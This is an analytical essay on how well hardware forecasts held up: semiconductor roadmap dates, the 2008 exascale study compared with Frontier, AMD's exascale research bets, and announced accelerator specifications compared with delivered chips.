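The entry two years ahead slipped by one year, the entry four years ahead by three, and the entry six years ahead by four. The 2017 figure was the most accurate, probably because manufacturers had already committed to a process for it. The 2020 column is itself a forecast for the later dates, so the real delays may be longer.

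IEEE kept the 8 nm half-pitch at 2028 in the 2022 edition of its roadmap, and its *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Lithography & Patterning* (2023) left the basic tables unchanged. The date has since moved to 2033, with 7 nm a year later, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a follow-up to a 2021 essay that relied on the roadmap. The 8 nm half-pitch was six to nine years away in 2015 and eight in 2020, and it is now seven years away, so its date has receded almost as fast as time has passed.

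The roadmap's explanation is that shrinking the wiring has become less necessary. Designers can pack transistors more closely by changing the layout of circuits together with the manufacturing process, or by moving the power supply to the back of the chip. Advanced packaging also lets them spread a design over several dies. This explanation is partly convincing, because TSMC's 3 nm process of 2023 increased the density of the densest chips by about 35%. But that was a small gain for a new node, so the industry has probably not made up for all the delay.

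Forecasts of when shrinking will end have also moved. Merritt (2017), in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, reported a forecast in an IRDS paper that smaller pitches and cells would keep reducing chip costs until 2024, with no room for more after that. Imec, a Belgian research centre, now expects transistor gate spacing to stop shrinking in 2030 and plans new generations up to 2038 (Tom's Hardware, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*). The limit has again turned out to be further away, although the two forecasts came from different organisations, so the later date is not simply a revision.

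On-chip memory has been harder to shrink than logic. Processors keep the data they use most often in SRAM, a fast type of memory built from the same transistors as the logic. TechInsights' *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?*, which draws on the firm's analyses of actual chips, dates the slowdown in shrinking the densest SRAM cells to 2018. The layout changes that helped shrink logic could do little more for SRAM. The memory cell in TSMC's N3E process, a version of its 3 nm node, is the same size as in its 5 nm process. TSMC and Intel both claim a density of 38 megabits per mm² for their next nodes, an improvement of slightly less than 20%.

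The ITRS partly predicted this. Its 2013 edition called for a replacement for SRAM by 2018 but did not propose one, and none has taken over. The entry was right about the need and the date, but it would have been wrong as a forecast of a new memory technology. SemiWiki expects transistors stacked on top of one another to cut the size of SRAM cells nearly in half from around 2029. This is another new technique that is several years away, and the record of earlier ones is a reason to allow for delay.

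### Which entries held up, and for how long

The latest version of IEEE's current list, the *IRDS Roadmap*, is a 2025 update. No systematic study appears to have compared every entry in the old editions with the outcome. Any accuracy rate would therefore be based on well-known cases, and people remember spectacular errors like the clock forecast better than the many routine entries that came true.

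The roadmaps were most reliable on the size of printed features, and in the 1990s the industry beat those targets even over long horizons. Forecasts for whole chips were much less reliable. Clock frequency depended on transistors, circuit design and cooling, and a limit on any one of them was enough to stop it from rising. Forecasts that depended on a new material also did badly. The roadmap repeatedly called for better insulators between a chip's wires. A researcher in the field, writing in Semiconductor Digest, dismisses these forecasts as "one ludicrous revision after another". He is not neutral, having argued against them at the time, but the roadmap's 2013 edition also reported no tangible progress since 2009 because of basic limits of the materials.

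A narrow forecast about a process already in use can be quite good. In 2020 the IRDS lithography team predicted how much EUV light manufacturers would need to print contact holes, the small openings that connect a chip's layers. It started from 36 millijoules per square centimetre at the 7 nm node and added about a third for each new node, which gave 64 at the 3 nm node. Two years later the team cited a result of 60 from ASML, which makes the machines, and counted its prediction as correct. The agreement is less exact than it looks, because the test holes were 40 nm apart and the forecast was for 34 nm. Still, the team had good data on a working process and was forecasting only a short way ahead.

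The 2013 ITRS acknowledged in its introduction that the committee had repeatedly had to reduce its projections beyond five years. The half-pitch dates suggest that projections only about four years ahead can also slip by several years. A forecaster cannot correct for this by adding a fixed delay to every date, because the 1992 roadmap was too cautious about feature size and the later ones were too optimistic. The team that sets device requirements for IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) 2024 Edition* (2024) still looks 15 years ahead.

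## The 2008 exascale target and the machine that reached it

The semiconductor roadmaps dealt mostly with components. In 2007 DARPA asked whether complete computers could become a thousand times more capable by 2015 and, if not, what stood in the way. Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, chaired a study group of engineers from universities, government and companies including Intel, IBM, Cray and Micron. Their report came out in 2008. The outcome is unusually easy to score because the goal specified a performance level, a date and a power limit, and two members of the group revisited it in 2022, when a machine had finally reached that performance level.

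### What the target required

The group measured progress from petascale machines, which perform 10^15 operations a second. The first was Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in 2008. A thousandfold gain meant one exaFLOP/s, or 10^18 operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010), which reprints the 2008 report, reports that the computing part of the machine could use at most 500 racks and 20 megawatts (MW). Reaching one exaFLOP/s within 20 MW requires 50 billion operations a second per watt, or 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. That energy had to cover the arithmetic, fetching the numbers from memory and moving them around the machine.

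The group chose the word "exascale" over "exaflops" because it wanted gains in memory and networks too. It estimated that a machine would need about 10 petabytes of main memory to run the standard speed test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), in a reasonable time, and about 100 petabytes to handle as wide a range of problems as petascale machines did. It also wanted at least part of the memory to transfer data at about an exabyte (10^18 bytes) a second. But the group accepted that the world would recognise an exascale machine by its HPL speed alone. HPL solves a very large set of linear equations, and the TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they run it.

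The target date was well ahead of the trend. The group's list of milestones dated the first machine to perform 10^9 operations a second to 1985 and the first to perform 10^12 to 1997, and the group expected the first petascale machine in 2008. Each thousandfold step had taken 11 or 12 years, so a trend baseline would have put exascale in 2019 or 2020. DARPA wanted the next step in seven years, which required growth of about 2.7 times a year instead of 1.8.

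### The best design the engineers could find

The group first projected existing kinds of supercomputer forward and found they would use far too much power. It then drew up a provisional design, the "aggressive strawman", based on the most efficient silicon technology it expected to have by about 2013. Each processor chip would have 16 gigabytes of memory and 742 simple cores, each with four arithmetic units. A cabinet would hold 384 of these chips, and reaching one exaFLOP/s would take 583 cabinets and 67.7 MW.

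That is 14.7 GFLOP/s per watt, less than a third of the target. Kogge later rounded the power down to 67 MW, which gives 14.9 GFLOP/s per watt. At 20 MW, the design would have reached about 30% of an exaFLOP/s. The group also called its power figure a best case because it excluded the power needed for memory error correction, spare components and distributing clock signals across each chip.

Arithmetic used only 17% of the strawman's power. Memory took 31%, the links between and within chips took 27%, and current leaking through transistors took 25%. Even if arithmetic had used no power, the machine would still have needed about 56 MW.

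The group named four challenges that existing trends would not overcome:

- **Power.** No combination of mature technologies came close to 20 MW.
- **Memory.** The strawman had only 3.6 petabytes, about a third of what the speed test called for. This was 0.0036 bytes for each FLOP/s, roughly a hundredth of the ratio in many supercomputers of the time.
- **Parallelism.** Clock frequencies had stopped rising, so programs might have to keep a billion threads (separate streams of instructions) busy at once.
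- **Reliability.** With about four million chips, the machine would suffer a failure every 35 to 39 minutes.

The engineers therefore told DARPA that they did not expect the target date to be met. The date did turn out to be wrong, so DARPA's target and the engineers' forecast need separate scores.

### Forecasts made along the way

By December 2009 the official date had moved from 2015 to 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's workshop report *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*. In November 2014 the U.S. Department of Energy (2014) planned to deploy exascale systems by 2023, so the date had moved back eight years in about six. The department met the 2023 target a year early. It had set that target nine years ahead, so a long horizon alone does not explain the earlier misses. The 2015 date was also much earlier than the trend baseline, whereas the 2023 date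 was later than it.

Some of the engineers became too pessimistic. insideHPC's *Is the Party Over for Exascale Ambitions* (2011) quotes Kogge as saying that such a machine might not be possible "anytime in the foreseeable future", but one was running 11 years later. AIwire (2013) reported that Feng, founder of the Green500 list of energy-efficient supercomputers, considered a target nearer 100 MW more realistic than 20 MW. An advisory report to the U.S. Department of Energy (2014) found that existing circuits used about ten times too much power, which did not rule out reaching the target with later circuits.

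The most careful forecast from this period is *Yearly Update* (Kogge and Resnick, 2013), a report written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. It checked the 2008 projections. The optimistic projection assumed that the energy needed to move data would fall as fast as computing speed rose, while the pessimistic one assumed that moving a bit would always take the same energy. The energy per operation of the machines built from 2008 to 2012 was roughly midway between the two projections.

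The projections of total speed were less accurate for machines built from large numbers of low-power chips. Buyers had mostly installed fewer cabinets than the model assumed. Energy per operation depends mainly on engineering, but the size of a machine also depends on how much someone will pay for it, which a hardware model cannot predict.

Kogge and Resnick also anticipated much of what happened. They rated machines that combined ordinary processors with GPUs as the most energy-efficient type, but noted that these had little memory and needed new programming methods that were not yet proven to apply as widely as the old ones. Memory per processor core was already shrinking. They thought that stacks of memory and logic chips might come within a small factor of 20 picojoules per operation. In 2013, their report gave readers good reason to expect a machine with plenty of FLOP/s and too little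 memory, but less help in predicting when it would arrive.

### Summit and Frontier

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed one exaFLOP/s in 2022. Kogge and Dally (2022), in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, compared it with the 2008 design and with Summit, Oak Ridge's 2018 machine. Both men had been in the 2008 group, so they were assessing their own work, though they list their mistakes at some length. William Dally had since moved to Nvidia, which made Summit's GPUs.

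| | Target for 2015 | 2008 strawman | Summit (2018) | Frontier (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFLOP/s per watt | 50 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 52.2 |
| Power for one exaFLOP/s | 20 MW | 67.7 MW | about 67 MW, if enlarged | about 19 MW |
| Cabinets | at most 500 | 583 | 256, for about 0.15 exaFLOP/s | 74, each more than twice the size of the strawman's |

Summit almost exactly matched the strawman's efficiency, but three years after the date the engineers had designed the strawman for, so their best case was a little optimistic about timing. Kogge and Dally call Summit an exascale "could have been", because a version 6.7 times as large would have reached one exaFLOP/s at about 67 MW. By this reckoning, a government willing to pay for the machine and its electricity could have had exascale computing in 2018. The 20 MW limit and the purchase price account for the four more years it took to reach exascale,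 during which efficiency rose about 3.6-fold.

Frontier met the target for speed and efficiency seven years late. Because growth slowed in 2013, it also came four years after the date that Kogge and Dally get by extrapolating the speeds of the top machines before 2008. The simpler baseline of one thousandfold step every 11 or 12 years gives a date only two or three years too early. Using DARPA's date instead of either extrapolation would have added three to five years of error to a forecast.

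The engineers' analysis was much more useful to forecasters than the 2015 target date. It gave them a sound reason to reject that date, and its estimate of what silicon could do was off by only about three years.

### What the engineers got right and wrong

Kogge and Dally's list of hits and misses mostly concerns the route to exascale.

| Subject | What the group expected in 2008 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
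| Basic technology | Ordinary silicon, with clock frequencies staying flat | Right |
| Processors | Identical chips with hundreds of simple cores | Partly right: GPUs have many simple cores, but each performs more operations at once, and ordinary processors direct them |
| Memory | Stacked memory chips | Right, but with more connections, each running more slowly |
| Network | Switches with many ports, arranged so that messages cross few links | Right |
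| Data movement | Takes more energy than arithmetic | Right |
| Cooling | About 150 watts per processor chip, before leakage | Too cautious: engineers can cool 500-watt chips |
| Reliability | One of four major obstacles | Too pessimistic |
| Machine learning and low-precision arithmetic | Not foreseen | Missed |

The errors about processors and cooling reinforced each other. The group assumed chips that ran fairly cool and had narrow cores, so its design needed almost 224,000 of them. Each chip had to connect to the network, and the switching used a great deal of power. Frontier has about 9,500 nodes (128 in each of 74 cabinets), each with four large GPUs. Its network is far smaller because it has fewer connections to serve.

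The group had some evidence for mixed designs at the time, since Roadrunner combined ordinary processors with a chip derived from one for game consoles. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Frontier, considers its 2012 machine, Titan, the decisive step. Titan used Nvidia GPUs when most people still associated them with gaming PCs. Doug Kothe, who directed the US Exascale Computing Project, recalls that not everyone in the field accepted that choice.

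The failure to foresee the role of machine learning matters most for forecasting AI. Summit's GPUs contained tensor cores, units that quickly multiply matrices of low-precision numbers. Al Geist, the facility's chief technology officer, remembers that Oak Ridge learned of them only when Summit was announced. The planners had expected supercomputers to suit fewer and fewer uses, but Summit turned out to be good at AI as well as simulation. The exascale target counted only 64-bit operations, so progress towards it did not measure the faster growth in speed at the 8-bit and 4-bit precisions that AI developers now use.

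### How the laboratories explain their success

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility discusses each of the four challenges in a separate account. On power, it credits the Department of Energy, which asked chip and computer makers for one exaFLOP/s at 20 MW and spent more than $300 million on research at six companies over eight years. AMD, which supplied Frontier's processors, took part in the programme, and the facility treats Frontier as proof that the funding worked.

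That is hard to establish, since nobody can observe what the companies would have built without the money. Gamers, and later AI developers, were also paying for better GPUs. The facility also has an interest in how the story is told. It says the 2008 group expected even an optimised machine to need over 150 MW, which is more than twice the figure for the strawman design and makes the later achievement look larger.

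For memory, the facility points to the stacked, high-bandwidth memory attached directly to Frontier's GPUs, which moves data about ten times as fast. It says that Frontier still performs about a billion operations at once, but that programmers can divide their work among thousands of GPUs and leave each GPU to handle thousands of operations in parallel. In a chart reproduced in Messina (2016), Shekhar Borkar of Intel attributes a factor of 670 in the step from petascale to exascale to parallelism, and only 1.5 to faster transistors, but the hardware and system software hid much of this parallelism from programmers.

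Reliability is the clearest case of a bottleneck that engineers worked around. Large machines regularly save a copy of their work, called a checkpoint, so they can restart from it after a failure. If saving takes minutes and failures come every half hour or so, the machine wastes much of its time. The 2008 group calculated that slow checkpoints to disk would leave the machine fully productive only 52% to 77% of the time. Checkpoints to flash memory would take at most three seconds and raise the figure to 95% or more.

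Frontier's designers did much the same, putting flash-type memory in each node, which cut checkpoint times from minutes to seconds. Failures became more frequent, as predicted, but did little harm. The 2008 report had already described this solution. But a follow-up DARPA study of reliability would have misled a forecaster, because it concluded, according to Richards and Campbell, that ordinary checkpointing could not work at this scale and that engineers needed entirely new techniques.

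Geist now says that exascale came in small steps and "didn't require this exotic technology that came out of that 2008 report", which is only partly fair. The strawman used ordinary silicon, and Robert Lucas, a member of the group, called its findings "remarkably conservative" in a presentation and said that exotic technology might not be necessary. But the group also recommended research into unconventional devices and optical links, and the wider DARPA project called for a new way of organising computation at every level, from hardware to software.

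Geist and Kogge also disagree about programming. Geist says no new methods were needed, while Kogge and Dally list new programming models among the things they failed to foresee. They may be using different starting points, since GPU programming was new in 2008 and familiar by 2022.

### Why FLOP/s outran memory

Frontier was about a thousand times as fast as Roadrunner on HPL, but memory capacity and bandwidth grew by less. Kogge and Dally find that memory capacity per FLOP/s fell more than tenfold and memory bandwidth per FLOP/s more than threefold. So total capacity grew by less than about a hundredfold, and total bandwidth by less than about 350-fold. Frontier has roughly 10 petabytes of memory, about three times as much as the strawman. This is what the group wanted for the speed test, but a tenth of what it wanted for general use.

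The test itself is part of the reason. To solve *n* equations in *n* unknowns, HPL performs about 2*n*³/3 operations on a table of *n*² numbers, so each number takes part in about 2*n*/3 operations, or nearly 670,000 for a million equations. A processor can fetch a block of numbers once and reuse it many times, so HPL has very high arithmetic intensity and needs only modest bandwidth.

Many scientific programs are more like a related test called HPCG. It also solves linear equations, but most entries in its table are zero and the processor can reuse very little data. Kogge and Dally estimate that HPCG needs 8 to 10 bytes from memory for every operation. Machines like Frontier don't have enough memory bandwidth to supply this, so they leave most of their arithmetic units idle and are far less energy-efficient on HPCG. Speeds on the test have also improved more slowly. The same shortage of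 bandwidth later became a problem for language models during decode.

Government funding also favored machines with less memory, because it asked companies for an exaFLOP/s within a fixed amount of power, and extra memory uses power without adding much to an HPL score. The 2008 group estimated that raising the memory of a single strawman cabinet from about 0.006 to 0.1 petabytes would add around half a megawatt to the 0.12 MW it already used. A designer who had to meet a target in FLOP/s per watt would naturally cut memory first. In 2013, Kogge and Resnick suspected that some of the efficiency gains since 2004 came from machines having relatively less memory.

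Officials knew of the problem and tried to correct for it. According to Messina, by 2016 the Exascale Computing Project had restated its goal as solving scientific problems 50 times faster, or 50 times more complex, than 20-petaFLOP/s machines could. The goal also limited power to 20 to 30 MW and faults to about one a week. The project paid for new scientific software as well. Fifty times 20 petaFLOP/s is still one exaFLOP/s, but a machine could not meet the restated goal by doing well on HPL alone.

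Kogge and Dally conclude that Frontier achieved the exascale goals for programs dominated by arithmetic, but not for those that depend on memory or bandwidth. Whether the 2008 target was reached therefore depends on which part of it a forecaster needed. Newspapers and rankings reported the HPL figure, but Frontier fell far short of the memory targets, which the group had deliberately included.

They also argue against setting another thousandfold target for HPL. They expect the energy of a 64-bit operation in the arithmetic unit to fall from about 10 picojoules to 2 or 3. A machine performing 10^21 operations a second would then draw 2 to 3 gigawatts for arithmetic alone, at least a hundred times the 2008 limit for a whole machine. They instead propose a 2036 target of thousandfold gains on particular applications such as climate modelling and machine learning, mainly through specialised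 processors and memory.

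## How one chip maker's ten-year research bets turned out

The 2008 study group designed a machine that nobody had committed to building. AMD, which later supplied Frontier's processors, had to choose in 2012 which technologies to develop for a computer still seven or eight years away. In 2023, Loh, Schulte and colleagues described those choices and their results in *A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey*. They were AMD employees judging their own work, which the US government had partly funded. They admit to several wrong guesses, but they also chose which projects to describe.

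### What the Energy Department asked for

In July 2011 the Department of Energy asked companies how they might build an exascale computer and what research it would take. The notice, Argonne National Laboratory's *Exascale Research and Development* (2011), offered no contracts. insideHPC's *E7 Issues Exacale RFI* (2011) explained that the department first wanted to learn what suppliers thought they could do.

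Loh and colleagues reproduce the department's main targets. The department still wanted one exaFLOP/s within 20 MW, with delivery in 2019–2020, and it wanted 0.3 exaFLOP/s on applications it had yet to choose. The whole system needed 128 petabytes of memory, some of which could be non-volatile (able to keep its contents without power). Each node, one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer, needed 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 400 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth.

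The 4 TB/s figure predated AMD's design and came from the U.S. Department of Energy, which listed it in March 2010 for a machine of 100,000 nodes, each performing 10 TFLOP/s. Officials also knew that it would be hard to reach. Department slides from March 2011 compared two industry projections for 2018. The energy of a 64-bit operation would fall from about 100 picojoules to 25, but moving one bit from memory to the processor would still take about 30. On those figures, a 20 MW exascale machine could fetch only about 0.1 bytes per operation. Keeping the ratio at 0.3 would require memory that used about a quarter of the projected energy per bit. The estimate was rough, because at 25 picojoules per operation the arithmetic alone would draw 25 MW, more than the whole machine's 20 MW.

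AMD took part in all five research programmes that the department funded from 2012. Four of them received about $445 million in public money, shared among several companies, according to figures in The Next Platform's *AMD’s Long And Winding Road To The Hybrid CPU-GPU Instinct MI300A* (2024).

### The 2012 concept

AMD's proposed chip, the Exascale Heterogeneous Processor, would put GPUs in the same package as a CPU, the processor that runs the operating system and any part of a program that has to run step by step. The GPUs and CPU would share memory, so programs would not need to copy data between them. The package would have eight CPU cores, 12 TFLOP/s of 64-bit GPU arithmetic and 128 GB of stacked memory with up to 4 TB/s of bandwidth.

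Part of this plan rested on work already under way. AMD had launched a combined CPU and GPU for consumers in 2011, and it was developing a graphics card with HBM that went on sale in 2015. Its other assumptions were more speculative:

- Manufacturers would be able to stack logic dies as they stacked memory, so that the CPU could sit on top of three layers of GPU.
- Non-volatile memory outside the package would provide most of the capacity. Many researchers feared at the time that ordinary memory chips would soon stop improving.
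- Small processors built into the non-volatile memory would work on data where it was stored, which would save the energy of moving it. Engineers call this processing in memory.
- Optical links would connect the package to the non-volatile memory and to other nodes, because light can carry more data for less energy.
- AMD would be using a 10 nm process by 2019–2020, compared with 32 nm in 2012.

An exascale machine would need at least 83,334 of these processors, even if each ran at its full 12 TFLOP/s. AMD expected the real number to exceed 100,000, since no machine runs at its full rated speed. With that many nodes, each could use at most 200 watts.

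### Three redesigns in six years

By 2014 AMD expected leading-edge silicon to become much more expensive. The Next Platform reports a projected 2.5x rise in cost per unit of area between the 14/16 nm and 5 nm generations. AMD had therefore decided to build its server processors from chiplets, small dies that it could reuse in several products, and wanted to use the same chiplets in the exascale processor.

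This commercial decision changed the whole layout. The server chiplets lay flat and took up space the memory had occupied, so the engineers moved the memory on top of the GPU dies. Only four stacks fitted there instead of eight, so each had to be twice as high, with 16 layers, to keep the same capacity.

AMD also dropped the non-volatile memory, partly because it would have been hard to program, since someone had to decide which data belonged in the fast memory and which in the slow. In one study, AMD asked the Energy Department's programmers to identify the data that their programs used most. Their choices were often poor because the processor already held much of that data in its on-chip cache, so it hardly mattered where the main copy was. AMD was also beginning to doubt that non-volatile memory would be commercially viable in time. Dropping it removed the need for optical links to that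 memory and weakened the case for processing in memory.

The 2014 layout had its own problems. Memory makers were unlikely to offer 16-layer stacks by 2020, and stacks that tall would have trapped heat from the GPU underneath. All the CPU dies were on one side and all the GPU dies on the other, so uneven heating could also have cracked the dies or their connections.

The 2016 concept went back to eight HBM stacks of eight layers but left them on top of the GPUs. To make room for more arithmetic, AMD moved some of the GPU's connecting circuits into an active interposer, a connecting layer that contains working circuits as well as wires. The resulting three levels of silicon were still hard to cool and even harder to manufacture. *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh and colleagues, 2024) compares the concept with V-Cache, which AMD did bring to market. V-Cache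 stacks a memory chiplet on a CPU chiplet of a few dozen square millimetres. The 2016 concept needed four GPU dies of about 100 mm² or more on an interposer of over 400 mm², with HBM on top of the dies.

Until 2018, AMD had designed each version to fit its standard server package. That year it switched to a larger package and no longer needed to stack logic dies. Two large GPU dies replaced the eight small ones, and the memory moved back beside them. Loh and colleagues describe the remaining concerns as mostly commercial. For example, the package fixed the ratio of CPU to GPU, and some customers would have wanted a different ratio. Smith and colleagues, writing a year later when AMD had a successor to present, found more technical faults. The reused server die kept the two GPUs far apart, and its links were too slow for HBM.

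### The first concept and Frontier's processor

AMD built none of the four concepts for Frontier. It had also been studying nodes with the CPU and GPUs in separate packages, and the final design drew on both lines of research. Each Frontier node has one CPU and four MI250X accelerators. Every processor can address all of the node's memory, so the node works much like four of the 2018 concepts joined together.

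| | 2012 concept | Frontier's MI250X accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 64-bit arithmetic | 12 TFLOP/s | 47.9 TFLOP/s |
| Stacked memory | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| Process node | 10 nm | 6 nm |
| Packaging | CPU stacked on three GPU dies, beside eight memory stacks | Two GPU dies beside eight memory stacks, with the CPU in a separate package |
| Links out of the package | Optical | Electrical |
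| Power | 160 W | 560 W |

The memory forecast was impressively close for one made a decade ahead. AMD got the capacity exactly right, and the actual bandwidth was only 20% lower than planned. But it underestimated arithmetic performance by a factor of four and power consumption by a factor of 3.5. Like the 2008 group, AMD had pictured a very large number of small, low-power processors. Frontier has 9,408 nodes, about a tenth of the number AMD expected.

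The memory forecast looks worse when bandwidth is compared with arithmetic speed. The 2012 concept could fetch 0.33 bytes for each operation (4 divided by 12), but the MI250X can fetch only 0.07. The original design's 83,334 or more processors would have had a combined bandwidth of at least 333 petabytes a second, compared with about 120 for all of Frontier's accelerators. Frontier's bandwidth works out to 0.11 bytes per operation at the speed it reaches on the standard test. The department's 2011 warning of about 0.1 was therefore a better forecast than the target it set a few months later.

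Frontier met the department's bandwidth target per node, but not in proportion to the arithmetic each node performs. The department asked for 4 TB/s per node, and the four accelerators in a Frontier node have 12.8 TB/s between them, more than three times as much. But the node also performs 16 times as much arithmetic as the 2012 concept. Frontier was also about two years late, and its total memory is roughly 10 petabytes, less than a tenth of the 128 petabytes requested.

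Loh and colleagues say Frontier far exceeded the target of 0.3 exaFLOP/s on applications, because a program that searches medical publications for hidden links sustained more than one exaFLOP/s. The department had set this target to check that the machine would suit many kinds of program, and a single success is weak evidence of that. Loh and colleagues also report that the memory-heavy HPCG test speeds up almost in proportion to how much of Frontier it runs on. This is good evidence that the network performs well, but the test could scale just as well on a machine whose nodes were all short of memory bandwidth.

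### Which ideas came back

AMD built its combined processor one generation later. In December 2023 it announced the MI300A, the processor for the El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Three CPU dies and six GPU dies sit on top of four active interposers and share 128 GB of HBM with about 5.3 TB/s of bandwidth. The MI300A uses both the stacked logic of the 2012 concept and the active interposers of 2016. Its bandwidth finally passed 4 TB/s in a single package, three to four years after the original date. At its peak of about 61 TFLOP/s, it still has only 0.09 bytes of bandwidth per operation.

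In 2012, AMD's engineers assumed that tiny solder bumps would connect the stacked dies. The MI300A instead uses hybrid bonding, which fuses the metal pads of two dies directly and conducts heat better. Nobody was considering that method for commercial products in 2012. AMD gained experience with it on the much smaller dies in V-Cache.

Sharing memory between CPU and GPU seems to help, as AMD had argued from the start. In AMD's own tests, a fluid dynamics program ran 2.75 times as fast on the MI300A as on the MI250X. The MI300A has only about 1.7 times the memory bandwidth and about 1.3 times the peak arithmetic speed, so much of the remaining speedup probably came from not copying data between CPU and GPU. But AMD chose a program that normally copies a lot of data, and it used newer software on the newer chip.

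The commercial worry about a fixed ratio of CPU to GPU was also justified. For customers running large language models, AMD replaced the three CPU dies with two more GPU dies and sold the result as the MI300X. Its memory stacks have 12 layers, still fewer than the 16 AMD assumed in 2014. AMD had planned the programme around scientific computing, but demand from machine learning changed the second generation.

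The record of the other ideas is poorer:

- **Non-volatile memory.** AMD tried many ways of combining it with faster memory. Many worked well on average but slowed some programs down unacceptably. Frontier's designers used flash storage in each node for one of its intended jobs, saving checkpoints quickly.
- **Processing in memory.** The technology was not ready in time for Frontier, and the MI300A does not use it either. Memory makers had presented working chips by 2022, which Loh and colleagues take as a sign that its time may be near.
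- **Optical links in the package.** These were also not ready for Frontier. Loh and colleagues point to start-ups with prototypes.

They call such ideas "deferred successes", a description nobody could prove wrong because it has no date attached. All three ideas missed the 2019–2020 target.

### Were quantities easier to predict than technologies?

AMD's experience suggests that engineers can predict a future machine's quantitative requirements better than the technologies that will meet them. Memory capacity and bandwidth per package ended up near the 2012 figures, although AMD had abandoned most of the technologies it first proposed. Frontier also stayed within 20 MW per exaFLOP/s after AMD had redesigned its processor several times.

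But AMD's own account contains exceptions. The engineers were right about some technologies, including using GPUs for most of the arithmetic, placing HBM beside the processor, and leaving out the GPU circuits needed only for graphics. They were badly wrong about some quantities, such as how much arithmetic each package would do and the number of nodes.

A better explanation is that the accurate forecasts concerned either work already in progress or requirements set by the customer. AMD was already developing HBM in 2012, so it was partly describing its own plans. The department had specified 4 TB/s and 20 MW, and AMD kept changing its design to get close to those figures. This is good evidence that AMD could build to a specification, but much weaker evidence that it could foresee what future machines would need. The targets that Loh and colleagues reproduce did not specify how much arithmetic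 each node should perform, and AMD's estimate of that was far off.

One company's history cannot show how often such bets succeed. Intel, Nvidia and IBM also received money under the last of the five programmes, and AMD published its retrospective after its processors had powered the first official exascale machine.

Outsiders would also have struggled to use AMD's concepts as forecasts. Some of the knowledge behind the 2012 design was not public at the time, and AMD did not publish a detailed account of the 2016 version until 2017. Anyone who relied on that account would have expected the first exascale machines to have memory stacked on top of their GPUs. AMD dropped that layout about a year later, and the MI300A does not use it.

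## Announced products and efficiency goals against what was delivered

A company has usually settled most of a chip's design by the time it puts the chip on its product roadmap, so its announcement should be more accurate than AMD's 2012 concept, which described a processor seven or eight years away. The table compares the announced specifications of six accelerators with what customers received. It uses memory capacity and bandwidth because makers often change the number format they use when reporting arithmetic speed.

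| Accelerator | Announced | Announced specification | Promised for | Shipped | Delivered specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Falcon Shores | February 2022 | CPU and GPU in one package, over 5 times the memory bandwidth of chips then on sale | 2024 | Never sold | None |
| Nvidia B200 | March 2024 | 192 GB, 8 TB/s | Late 2024 | Around the end of 2024 | 180 GB, 8 TB/s |
| AMD MI325X | June 2024 | 288 GB, 6 TB/s | Late 2024 | Late 2024 | 256 GB, 6 TB/s |
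| AMD MI355X | October 2024 | 288 GB, 8 TB/s | Second half of 2025 | June 2025 | 288 GB, 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | March 2025 | 288 GB, 13 TB/s | Second half of 2026 | August 2026 | 288 GB, 22 TB/s |
| Google Ironwood (TPUv7) | April 2025 | 192 GB, 7.2 TB/s | Late 2025 | November 2025 | 192 GB, 7.4 TB/s |

The five chips that reached the market arrived roughly on time. Nvidia had to redesign part of the B200 in 2024 to get more working chips from each wafer, and had only just brought it into full production by March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. Google does not publish a multi-year TPU schedule. It announced Ironwood about seven months before customers could rent it, when the design was already complete, so the close match between announcement and delivery is not very impressive.

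A small cut to an announced specification can remove a much larger share of the promised improvement. Tom's Hardware's *AMD reveals core specs for Instinct MI355X CDNA4 AI accelerator* reported that AMD reduced the MI325X's memory by 11%. The chip's predecessor had 192 GB, so the improvement fell from 50% to 33%. Roadmaps also tend to leave out the specifications that get worse. heise online's *AMD sacrifices classic computing power for AI in the Instinct MI350X/MI355X* describes how AMD halved the speed of 64-bit matrix arithmetic to make room for faster low-precision units.

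### How Rubin's specifications changed

The largest error in the table was an underestimate of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin GPU. In March 2025 Nvidia announced that Rubin would have 13 TB/s of bandwidth from HBM4, the newest memory generation (HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU*). It still gave that figure late in the year (Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*). In January 2026 Nvidia specified 1.6 PB/s for a rack of 72 GPUs (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*), which is about 22 TB/s per GPU, or 70% more than it had first announced.

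Extrapolating from past chips would have predicted memory bandwidth more accurately than Nvidia's roadmap did. Bandwidth rose from 3.35 TB/s on the H100 to 8 TB/s on the B200, about two years later. Another increase by the same ratio gives 19 TB/s, which is 13% too low, while the announced 13 TB/s was 41% too low. Starting the trend from the A100's 2 TB/s in 2020 gives 16 TB/s, which is also closer than the announced figure. AMD had meanwhile announced a rival chip with 19.6 TB/s, which may have encouraged Nvidia to ask memory makers for faster stacks.

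Rubin's training performance also seemed to improve, but mostly because Nvidia switched from quoting 8-bit arithmetic to quoting 4-bit. It advertised 1.2 exaFLOP/s per rack at 8 bits in 2025 and 2.5 exaFLOP/s at 4 bits in 2026. Multiplied by bit width, the figures are 9.6 and 10, almost the same. Nvidia also renamed the rack from NVL144 to NVL72 because it went back to counting packages instead of dies. TrendForce (2025) had reported Huang's practice of counting dies.

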